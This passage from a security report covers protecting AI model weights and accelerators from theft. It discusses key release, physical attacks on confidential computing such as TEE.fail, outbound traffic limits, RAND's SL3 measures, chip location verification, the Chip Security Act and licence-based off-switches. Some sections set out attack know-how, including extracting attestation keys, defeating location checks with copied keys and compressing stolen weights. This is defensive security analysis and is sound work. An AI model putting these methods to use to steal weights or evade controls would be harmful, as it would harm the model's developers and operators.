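The proof covers only the software loaded at the start, so it doesn't rule out an intruder who later gets inside the protected area by exploiting a flaw in the approved program. RAND therefore wants the protected area to run only audited code that can output the model's answers and nothing else. The operator also has to protect the list of approved software, since anyone who can edit it can approve a program that copies the weights. Someone other than the cluster's administrators should control that list.

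Attestation also doesn't establish who has the server. A stolen machine with unmodified software would pass. The key server should therefore accept requests only over the operator's private network, and a person should approve any unplanned restart. Location verification could add another check.

Researchers disagree about whether newer NVIDIA GPUs encrypt the weights in their own memory. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 leaves this memory unencrypted, but the newer B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts it. That paper did not include tests of a B100, because no cloud company yet offered one in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) says that the weights are in plain text on both generations and that the chip only controls which programs may read them. It also says that encrypting the memory would slow down every calculation. An operator should assume that the weights are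 readable in GPU memory, although this memory is hard for a thief to reach because it is built into the GPU's package.

### What a thief gets

The value of a stolen server to someone who wants the weights depends mainly on whether it is running and where the keys are:

| What the thief has | Drive locking only | Key on a separate server | Separate key and confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
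| A server that is switched off | Unreadable data, unless the server unlocks itself | Unreadable data | Unreadable data |
| Administrator access to a running server | The weights | The weights, once a program has loaded them | Unreadable data, unless the thief gets a copying program approved |
| Physical access to a running server | Probably the weights | Probably the weights | Possibly the weights |
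| The server and its keys | The weights | The weights | The weights |

Burglars have to unplug a server to carry it away, so they normally end up with one that is powered off. Keeping a DGX B300 running in a van would take several kilowatts, even if it were idle. Ordinary memory can keep readable traces of data for a short time after the power goes off, but AMD told Ars Technica that its memory encryption can mitigate attacks on memory taken from a machine that is off.

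Nothing helps in the bottom row. The Advania burglars had a plan of the server room, and a crew with such information could also find out which small box holds the keys. If the operator keeps its key server in the same rack, the thieves may take it without knowing what it is.

After a theft, the operator should immediately block the missing server from receiving keys. It should encrypt its remaining copies of the weights with a new data key, then destroy every copy of the old keys, including backups, so that the stolen files are permanently unreadable. Changing the master key alone is not enough, because anyone who later obtained the old keys could still read the files on the stolen drives.

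### Physical attacks on confidential computing

In the autumn of 2025, researchers announced three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that broke some of the guarantees of confidential computing. All three require physical access to the server. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, and the university said the equipment cost less than €50. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

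The TEE.fail attack also works on DDR5 memory, which current servers use. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) credits researchers led from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and lists Xeon 6 among the affected processors. The DGX B300's main processors are Xeon 6 models. In the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Goodin (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000, one version fitted in a briefcase, and the physical attack took three minutes. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. Goodin describes demonstrations on equipment the researchers had set up themselves, not thefts by criminals.

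The TEE.fail researchers could obtain data that the processor was supposed to hide and extract the secret key that some Intel processors use to sign their attestations. Someone with that signing key can make an unprotected machine look protected, so a key server would send it the key to the weights. The attack also affects NVIDIA's GPUs because their confidential mode relies on the main processor, the researchers told SecurityWeek. NVIDIA's attestation reports were also not tied to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers could present a genuine report from a different GPU.

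The chip makers' replies suggested that a quick fix was unlikely. Intel said its technology is not meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it plans no mitigations. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

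The weakness comes from a trade-off between security and speed. The affected processors use a form of memory encryption that turns the same data into the same coded text each time, so an observer can look for matches. Intel used a stronger form, which varies the coded text, when its technology had to protect at most 256 megabytes. Servers need to protect terabytes, and the stronger form would slow them down considerably. An Intel spokesman said that a full solution would add significant costs.

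The makers can reasonably exclude some attacks from their promises, but customers needed to know that physical attacks were excluded. Goodin found that NVIDIA had claimed its technology protected against "anyone with physical access to the servers". HD Moore, a security researcher with more than 30 years' experience, told him that protection from people with physical access was "the entire point". RAND had noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs lacked protection against physical attacks. It recommends the technology from SL4 upwards, but only with that protection.

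Unplugging a server clears the key to the weights from its memory, so a stolen server is a poor target for these attacks. But the thieves may be able to extract the machine's attestation key and use it later to pass the key server's checks. The operator should therefore remove a stolen server and its GPUs from the list of trusted machines, and keep them off it even if the police recover them. Secret Network, a blockchain service that relied on Intel's technology, restricted itself to a list of known machines after WireTap. A cluster operator can do this more easily because it owns all the machines.

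An undetected visit to the servers could be worse than a theft. KU Leuven warns that data-centre maintenance staff could carry out its attack without leaving a trace. The TEE.fail equipment doesn't have to stay connected, so a search the next morning might find nothing. Operators still need locked racks and switches that detect when a server case is opened, and an employee should watch any repair. If someone opens a case without permission, the operator should treat that server's keys as stolen.

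### Limiting the outbound connection

A copy of a large model takes time to leave over a network. The time is

transfer time = file size in bits ÷ speed in bits per second

Transferring one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an office network, and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. A thief could finish the faster transfer during one night shift, but the slower one would continue through at least one weekend and several working days, when somebody might notice it.

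A cluster that only answers questions in text can work within the slower limit. One server's text output would average about 2 megabits per second at the higher of the two estimates, 5.8 billion tokens a day, assuming about four bytes per token. Sending each word in its own message adds a lot of overhead, so the server should send several words at a time. The operator should limit only outgoing traffic, because downloading a 500 GB model under the same limit would take more than four days.

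Thieves can make the file smaller before they send it. Ordinary compression, the kind used for documents, doesn't shrink weights much, but reducing their precision does. RAND advises operators to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits of each number. It adds that many models consist of partly separate sections, called experts, and that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. The following figures start with a 1-terabyte model at 8 bits per parameter:

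| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| A 4-bit version | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| An adapter for a public model | 1 GB | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |

The last row shows a problem for many local clusters. If the secret is an adapter, a thief can copy it within minutes, even over the slow connection. Retraining the whole model instead may not help much, because the thief needs only the differences from the public version, and those may compress well. Encryption and control over who can read the files protect such models far better than a slow connection does.

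The limit has to apply to the total across all of a site's connections. Besides the main internet line, a site may have a backup line, a separate connection for the management plane, office Wi-Fi and a phone that can act as a modem. At 10 megabits per second each, these five connections would carry the terabyte in less than two days. The operator should enforce the limit on equipment that the cluster's administrators can't reconfigure.

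Weights can also be copied to removable media without using the network. A portable drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second can copy a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes and fits in a pocket. Disabling unused ports and locking the racks makes such copying harder. Someone should also count the spare drives, since a technician could copy the weights to a spare and report it as faulty.

A speed limit works best with an alarm on the total volume. At 10 megabits per second, a connection can carry 108 GB a day. If the cluster normally sends 5 GB a day, a thief copying at full speed would set off an alarm at 20 GB within a few hours. A thief who copied only 10 GB a day would not set it off, but would need 100 days to copy the terabyte. The operator can compare monthly totals to catch slow copying, but is unlikely to spot the theft of a single adapter this way.

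RAND gives much stricter examples for researchers who need to run their own programs on a model's weights. One is an output limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, at which sending out a terabyte would take about 285 years. This limit equals about 110 bytes, or nearly 900 bits, per second, rather than the roughly 100 bits per second RAND gives, but the difference hardly matters at such low speeds.

In another, less safe example, RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. Together, those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, or 60 per cent of a 1-terabyte model, although RAND's own target is less than 1 per cent a year. A thief would have to control all 50 accounts to take that much, but a site still needs to limit everyone's combined output as well as each person's.

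### What SL3 requires

For SL3, the nominal target against organised crime, RAND adds these main measures to those of the lower levels:

| Area | Measures that RAND adds at SL3 |
|---|---|
| Storage | A small number of central locations; no private copies; machines that hold weights or keys have no less secure uses |
| Access to weights | Only through software that resists copying, a channel with a strict output limit, or an isolated network |
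| Number of people | At most 100 with output-limited access, 50 with access on an isolated network and 20 who can copy the weights |
| Approval | Two people for changes to sensitive code; several people, including a senior executive, for each full copy |
| Monitoring | Automatic alarms for unusual traffic, manual checks of samples, and comparison of software with a protected reference copy |
| Building | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route in; frequent searches for intruders (for example hourly) and for unauthorised devices (monthly) |
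| Staff | Background checks for everyone, repeated screening every six months for people with sensitive access, and a way to report concerns |
| Suppliers | Security as strong as the operator's own; no outside service with access to the weights |
| Updates | Critical fixes within two days on personal devices and seven days on working servers |
| Testing | Continuous attempts to break in, including by an elite outside team with employee passwords and the system's code |
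| Decoys | Fake weights or systems that raise an alarm when somebody opens them |
| Security team | At least two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is more |
| Independent layers | Two, each meant to hold if the other fails completely |

RAND also includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for contractors that handle sensitive government information. RAND warns that many experts consider decoys ineffective. The limits on access also hinder legitimate work, because popular tools for finding faults in a model or studying how it works need to read all its weights.

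A small operator can't meet SL3 as written, because a company with ten employees can't have a security team of two dozen. But its small size makes some of the other measures easier. Perhaps only three people need access to the weights, and the company can keep one encrypted copy and one backup instead of tracking hundreds of copies.

The order of RAND's levels is also a poor guide to what a small operator should do first. RAND leaves confidential computing and hardware-enforced output limits until SL4, partly because confidential computing on GPUs was new in 2024. If an operator's servers already support confidential computing, setting up attested key release may cost less than hiring one guard. This would make a stolen administrator password much less useful to a gang, though the site would still fall short of SL4.

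### Whether AI companies meet SL3

Outsiders have little evidence of how well the largest AI developers protect their weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that all the developers whose policies it compared promised to protect weights against increasingly capable thieves, but these promises are not evidence that the developers have reached the level of security they promised.

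In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had put its own third level of protection into effect for its model Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing traffic, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. Anthropic's level is not equivalent to RAND's SL3, which covers insiders, because it excludes sophisticated insiders.

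The claim that no company met SL3 comes from Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The paper's title page is dated September 2024, so the claim was already ten months old when the paper appeared online in July 2025. Belfield cites RAND for the definition of the levels but gives no audit or other evidence of what individual companies had done.

Later estimates are higher. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3, and added that a few might be starting on SL4 measures and that some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, rates the leading companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most leading developers might already be using the basic measures that protect research secrets, but made no such claim about the more demanding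 ones.

These estimates suggest that Belfield's claim is out of date, but they come from outsiders and don't rest on published audits. The 2026 commentary also describes a reported breach at Anthropic that April, in which unauthorised users reached the Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The commentary doesn't mention stolen weights, but SL3 requires suppliers to be as secure as the company itself, and this contractor apparently was not.

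A developer that licenses a closed model to a local operator creates another site from which the weights can be stolen. Before the developer sends the model, the two should agree on who will hold the keys. If the developer runs the key server, it can refuse to release the key after a theft, but the operator then depends on the developer's network and goodwill every time it restarts the cluster.

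## Tracing stolen hardware and verifying its location

A GPS tracker helped police find one of two stolen trailers near Chicago in June 2026, but that trailer held copper wire worth about $300,000. Kundu reports in *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* that the tracker was still sending its position from a truck yard when the Cook County sheriff's office received a tip on 18 June. Somebody had replaced the trailer's Alabama number plate with an Indiana plate that was itself recorded as stolen. Police found the other trailer, which held about $1 million in data-centre equipment, only because the yard's owner told them that the suspects had left it there a week earlier.

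### Trackers and serial numbers

Recovering stolen hardware with a tracker requires a charged battery, a signal, somebody watching the map and police who will go and look. Most trackers find their position by satellite and report it over the mobile-phone network, so a metal container or a basement can block their signals by accident. Thieves can also jam or spoof the signals, or leave the tracker behind with the trailer.

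A tracker inside the server is harder for a thief to leave behind. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities targeting smugglers hid trackers in the packaging of some shipments, and sometimes inside the Dell and Super Micro servers themselves. An operator could ask its supplier to do the same for a delivery. However, the server's metal case weakens the signal, and a small battery would probably run out long before a theft two years after delivery.

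Serial numbers can help identify stolen hardware without a battery-powered tracker. After thieves took the two pallets of RTX 5090 gaming cards from São Paulo's airport in September 2026, one card soon appeared on the online marketplace OLX for more than $6,000. The seller had posted clear photographs of the serial number, and a Brazilian television network matched it to the missing shipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPUs from stolen $470,000 Nvidia RTX 5090 shipment at Brazil airport*. The listing then disappeared. The report doesn't identify the seller or mention the recovery of any cards.

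The airport's records were less useful. Police believe two forklift operators removed the pallets on 21 September, three days before customs registered the shipment and four days before it was cleared for release. A third employee allegedly released the goods in the computer system. Although a serial number can identify a stolen card, discovering that the pallets were gone would have required a physical check.

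Serial numbers can help trace stolen hardware only if the operator recorded them before the theft, for each GPU as well as each server, and kept the list away from the hardware. Someone also has to see the number, but a careful seller crops it out of the listing photograph, and a server that goes straight to a buyer in Shenzhen is never listed. Thieves can also replace the labels. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests checking printed serial numbers first, then switching the chip on and having it prove who made it and which chip it is.

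It is unclear whether buyers can check any register of stolen accelerators. American police can enter stolen goods by serial number in the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database, but the public can't search it. NVIDIA and the server manufacturers may keep their own lists, and an operator should ask them what they do with serial numbers reported stolen. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, set up a central registry of chips and their owners. The registry is meant to catch smuggling, but it could also help buyers avoid stolen chips if BIS recorded thefts in it and let buyers ask about a chip.

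For now, the operator itself has to send the numbers to the police, its insurer, the manufacturer and the larger refurbishers. It can also search online marketplaces for the model, though that takes patience and depends on a seller being careless.

### How a reply time limits distance

Location verification uses a chip's built-in identity to check where it is. Recent data-centre GPUs each contain a unique secret cryptographic key, which they already use for remote attestation. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, lists finding stolen or missing chips among the uses of location verification.

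The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature with the chip's public key, which can verify a signature but can't produce one.
4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

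Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The conversion in the last step is

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. A signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 km.

Suppose that landmarks A and B are 1,000 km apart. A receives a signed reply after 4 milliseconds, so the chip is within 400 km of A. B receives its reply after 7 milliseconds, so the chip is within 700 km of B. The chip must be where the two circles overlap, in a lens-shaped area about 100 km wide and 440 km long. A third landmark to the north or south would shorten the lens.

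In practice the circles are larger. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists indirect routes and network congestion among the reasons why delay is a poor measure of distance. Signing adds delay too, and if it takes 10 milliseconds that the landmark can't safely subtract, the limit grows by 1,000 km. All these delays make the chip look farther away than it is, so the result is less precise but still correct.

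Satellite positioning would be more exact than the delay method, but GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. The delay method needs a reply from the chip, which a chip in a crate can't give. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method therefore can't detect a diversion during shipping or storage. An operator still needs trackers on hardware in transit, whatever its chips can do once they are running.

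### Relays, copied keys and silence

Suppose somebody moves the chip to a place 2,000 km from landmark A and wants A to believe that it never left. The table shows what A would measure:

| Situation | Reply time at A | What A can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Chip at its proper site | 4 milliseconds | It is within 400 km |
| Chip moved, connected normally | At least 20 milliseconds | It may be up to 2,000 km away or more |
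| Chip moved, relay at the old site | At least 20 milliseconds | The same |
| Chip moved, its key copied to a computer at the old site | 4 milliseconds | It is within 400 km, which is false |
| Chip switched off or blocked | No reply | Very little |

A relay (a computer that passes messages on) at the old site would receive A's challenge almost at once, but it couldn't sign the random number because it doesn't have the key. It would have to forward the challenge to the chip and wait for the answer. That round trip takes at least as long as a direct one, and longer if the relay holds a message back.

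Copying the key defeats the check, because the computer at the old site can then sign without the chip, which can be working somewhere else. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from Intel processors, so it doesn't prove that anyone can copy a GPU's key, but it makes it risky to assume that nobody ever will.

A burglar has little use for either trick, because the operator can see that the machine is gone. Pretending that a machine hasn't moved helps a smuggler or a dishonest lessee, who needs the seller or lessor to keep believing it is where the contract requires.

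A chip's reply time puts a firm limit on its distance only if the landmark's owner assumes a high enough signal speed. Radio signals in air travel about 50 per cent faster than light in fibre, so a chip 600 km away could reply over a direct microwave link in 4 milliseconds and appear to be within 400 km if the owner assumes fibre speed. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre lines can also make a chip look closer, but this is a danger mainly if the owner estimates distance from the usual speed of ordinary internet connections. Assuming the speed of light in air avoids both errors, though it widens the circle in which the chip could be.

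An attacker who controls a landmark can report false times, and the landmark's owner may also have reasons to ignore wrongdoing. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmarks. It also recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands several times.

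The easiest way to evade the check is to stop a chip from responding. This silence proves little, because legitimately owned chips may also be switched off, behind a firewall or broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, about 450 of every 100,000 monitored GPUs would go silent each year from breakdowns alone, while the theft of one DGX B300 would account for eight. The system's owner would have to follow up each silent chip in some other way.

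One way to verify a chip's location is to inspect it on site. Another, which Avellar and Grunewald suggest for exported chips, is to name a chip by its serial number and require the owner to send it to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it hard to bring the chip back from another country in time. A company that leases out servers could include a similar demand in its contracts, though removing a GPU from a B300 server means taking the machine out of service for a while.

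A local operator can find out why a chip is not responding more easily than a regulator can, because it can go to the rack and look. After a burglary, however, the operator already knows that the server is missing and needs to find out where it went. It can do so only if the new owner connects the server to the internet and allows it to respond to a location check. A buyer in China who paid $3 million for the server can avoid this by running models on a closed network for years.

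### Accuracy on real chips

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented NVIDIA GPUs and tested whether the machines were where the hosts claimed. For a B200, a close relative of the B300, they used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of volunteer-hosted measuring devices. The nearest probe received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of that probe. Together, the measurements placed the machine within 44 km of the advertised data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tested.

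The researchers excluded one of the 169 probes because it had reported an impossibly fast reply for its registered position. The probe was probably not where its owner had said, so the locations of landmarks need checking as well.

For an older V100 GPU, the nearest useful probe was farther away, so the test could place the machine only within 270 km of its declared site. A third test timed connections from a machine said to be in Sofia, Bulgaria, to 30 distant landmarks instead of using nearby probes. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, so it couldn't rule out Reykjavik. The researchers had to rule it out with other evidence, including which company ran the network.

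The best of these results, a circle with a radius of 44 km, covers about 6,000 square kilometres, which is too large an area to lead police to a warehouse. Export officials want to know whether hardware is in, say, California or China, and could easily use the result for that. A detective might use it to work out which city's police to contact.

The test also didn't include a determined attempt to cheat. The timed replies came from an open network port on the rented machine, and no GPU signed them with NVIDIA's key. The researchers instead identified each GPU by tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach memory. They argue that this fingerprint prevents relay attacks, but they measured it separately from the network delay, so a relay could perhaps have answered the probes while the GPU ran elsewhere. They acknowledge that a host can cut the power or refuse to run the test.

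There has also been a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100. Transformer calls it successful, and Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary, but neither source gives its accuracy.

NVIDIA now has its own product, Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small open-source program on each server, which sends data such as temperature and usage to NVIDIA's cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and that on the latter two it also uses attestation to confirm that the chips are genuine. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that NVIDIA can estimate which country a chip is in from the time its server takes to communicate with NVIDIA's computers. Neither article gives a measured accuracy for these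 estimates.

The software was optional when NVIDIA introduced it in December 2025. Jacobs judged in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline it. In November 2026, NVIDIA made enrolment a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, it announced that it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software.

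The company says the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that it will inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for refusing, and TecnoAndroid reports that it gave no timetable.

A small operator can use Fleet Intelligence for free, and an alert that a server has stopped reporting would be useful. The service is less likely to help find a stolen server, because it relies on ordinary software that a thief removes by wiping the drives. The last recorded location will then be the operator's own building. The service would help theft victims more if NVIDIA checked every chip that reports in against a list of stolen ones. An honest second-hand buyer who installed the program would then quickly learn that the chip was stolen, and the owner would quickly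 learn that it had turned up. None of these accounts describes such a check.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. It was close to becoming law as of 4 December 2026. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, and its supporters cited a finding by the House's China committee that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used restricted NVIDIA chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

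On 28 June the act's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, and negotiators then had to merge the two. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, agreed to include the act, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland, who cited unnamed people familiar with the talks. They told her that the act and two related bills had changed very little. Negotiators had not yet released the merged text, and Congress still had to pass it.

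The requirements have become looser since 2025. The first column below comes from the original Senate bill (U.S. Congress) and from *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), which compares the bill with the committee's text. The last column comes from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirements | 180 days after the act becomes law | One year | One year |
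| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | A mechanism that reliably shows illegal diversion | The same, as far as it fits the Commerce Department's own recommendations |
| Reports to BIS when a check fails | Required within 180 days | Required by a rule due within one year | The rule "may include" them |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |

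Avellar and Grunewald still quote the 2025 wording, which makes the bill sound stricter than it had become. Under the June text, a company wouldn't have to use reply times. The Commerce Department could instead accept regular on-site inspections, or statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips. The department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

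### Arguments for and against the act

Supporters say that the technology exists and is cheap. IAPS researchers estimate that the necessary software would cost less than $1 million to develop. Transformer reports their estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. These figures come from an advocate, since IAPS proposed the method and employs Grunewald. CSET is more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It concludes that reply-time checks backed by physical inspections would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that the shortcomings of these checks have received too little attention.

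In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the location-verification requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. He had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine. But two and a half weeks later the company announced compulsory use of its own location software, which is hard to reconcile with the association's doubts.

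Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that real-time tracking won't work at scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities, and a location means little without context. The trials suggest that officials can check which country a machine is in when its operator cooperates, but they don't show how well the method would work against a smuggler with money and engineers. A correct location also doesn't reveal who is using the chip, since a criminal or a Chinese company can rent it from abroad.

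Opponents also fear that foreign customers will distrust American chips and buy from Chinese makers such as Huawei. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of NVIDIA's products, and NVIDIA has publicly denied that they contain back doors or kill switches, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", which overstates what the act does. The June text says only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or anything else that hinders the chip, so it doesn't forbid manufacturers from adding one. The paper argues more convincingly that the inspection option suits sites with no internet connection.

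Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that the act is too weak. "Periodic" inspections may give a dishonest owner time to move hardware around before the inspectors arrive, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes. The first criticism is persuasive, given the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, but the department could address it with unannounced visits, which the text allows.

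### Chips stolen inside the United States

The act would do almost nothing for an American operator whose servers are stolen before they are exported. Its requirements apply to chips exported or transferred to or within a foreign country, and a separate clause in the June text provides that nothing in it directs the department to apply them to chips in the United States. The optional record of locations also covers only exported chips. A server stolen in California would therefore fall outside the system while it remained in the country.

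If thieves smuggle a stolen chip to China, they have exported it, so in principle it should have a verification mechanism, but they will not install one. NVIDIA might find it simpler to put the same software into every chip it sells. A stolen chip could then respond to a verification challenge, but nobody would have a duty to send one. Gaming cards like those stolen in São Paulo are outside the act wherever they are, because it covers only products designed or marketed for data centres.

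An operator in another country could benefit more, since its American chips would arrive with whatever mechanism the department required. But the act focuses on "destinations of concern", meaning countries under a US arms embargo and any others that the department adds. If thieves took a server from Frankfurt and sold it in Warsaw, a check designed for the act might not flag the move.

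## Locks, licences and off-switches for stolen chips

A lock could stop a stolen chip's new owner from using it, which location tracking alone can't do. It would also lower the price thieves can get, even in countries where the police won't look for the chip. Engineers have published several designs, but no manufacturer is known to sell an AI accelerator that stops working when stolen.

| Feature | Effect on a stolen chip | Status |
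|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and rollback protection | None, if the firmware is genuine and current | On sale |
| Remote attestation | It works, but can't get keys from an operator that has blocked it | On sale |
| Paid feature licences | Some functions stay off until the customer pays | Intel has sold them for ordinary processors |
| Activation at an approved site | It won't start anywhere else | Proposed |
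| Expiring licence in firmware | It stops when the licence runs out | Proposed, perhaps possible on existing chips |
| Embedded off-switches | The same, but much harder to bypass | Proposed for future chips |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | It stops after tampering or when a rule forbids the work | Proposed, though some components exist |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a comparison between one of these proposals and Intel On Demand, which Intel made to sell upgrades rather than to deter theft. Customers pay to unlock functions already present in a processor.

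### Checks at start-up

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip. On NVIDIA's H100, a security component checks that the firmware is genuine before the GPU can start (secure boot), and rollback protection blocks versions older than a stored minimum. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) cites NVIDIA's product brief for both features. A stolen GPU with genuine firmware passes both checks, so neither feature hinders a thief. But a lock written into firmware would be useless without them, because the thief could load an older version that lacks the lock.

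NVIDIA tried a similar restriction in 2021, when it limited how fast some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on one model, and by mid-2022 outside programmers had found a way round it. Petrie expects a licence check to be simpler to build, because it doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work.

The mildest kind of lock keeps a chip inactive from the factory until the seller activates it at the approved site. That would protect shipments by lorry but not installed servers, whose chips would already be active. A stricter version, region locking, disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. Buyers could then no longer avoid location checks by keeping a server on a closed network, but this would also affect honest operators who have good reasons for using one.

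### Licences that run out

The American think tank CNAS (2024) outlined a security module that would stop a chip from working unless it had valid firmware and, where required, an up-to-date licence. Petrie worked out a minimal version that might run on chips already sold.

In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file signed by a regulator. It contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence is its own, and rejects any licence number that isn't higher than the last one it used. It then counts down and halts at zero. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At an assumed 2 billion cycles per second, it would last

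10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days

The chip needs permanent memory to record which licences it has used, or its owner could reuse the same licence forever. Tiny fuses inside the chip could do this, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of them may be unused. If a chip had 100 and burned one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years.

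In the simplest version of this design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when burglars unplug the server. Petrie also suggests storing several unused licences on the chip so that work isn't interrupted, but burglars would take those too. An operator worried about theft would want to keep its spare licences elsewhere. A more complicated variant avoids the problem by making the chip request fresh authorisation each time it starts.

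The lock can slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a GPU whose licence has expired drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. That would ruin a server's value for training models. But a server that could otherwise process 5.8 billion tokens a day, the higher of the two estimates used earlier, would still process 58 million, enough for 29,000 scam replies of 2,000 tokens each.

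### Thousands of locks in one chip

A firmware lock gives a skilled attacker a few critical points to aim at. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to spread the lock over thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, inside each chip. Every block works as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero. It generates a nonce, a random number it will use only once.
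2. The chip sends the nonce out, probably through its owner, to an authoriser, which is whoever holds the licensing key.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

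That part is small but essential, and does something like adding numbers or directing data left or right. If enough blocks stop working, the chip produces wrong results and nobody can use it.

Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, because the chip stops unless permission keeps arriving. Withholding permission works even on a stolen server in a shielded room with no internet connection, where an off signal could not reach it. The random nonce prevents reuse, because a licence signed for an earlier nonce fails. The main version also stores no secret on the chip for a thief to read out.

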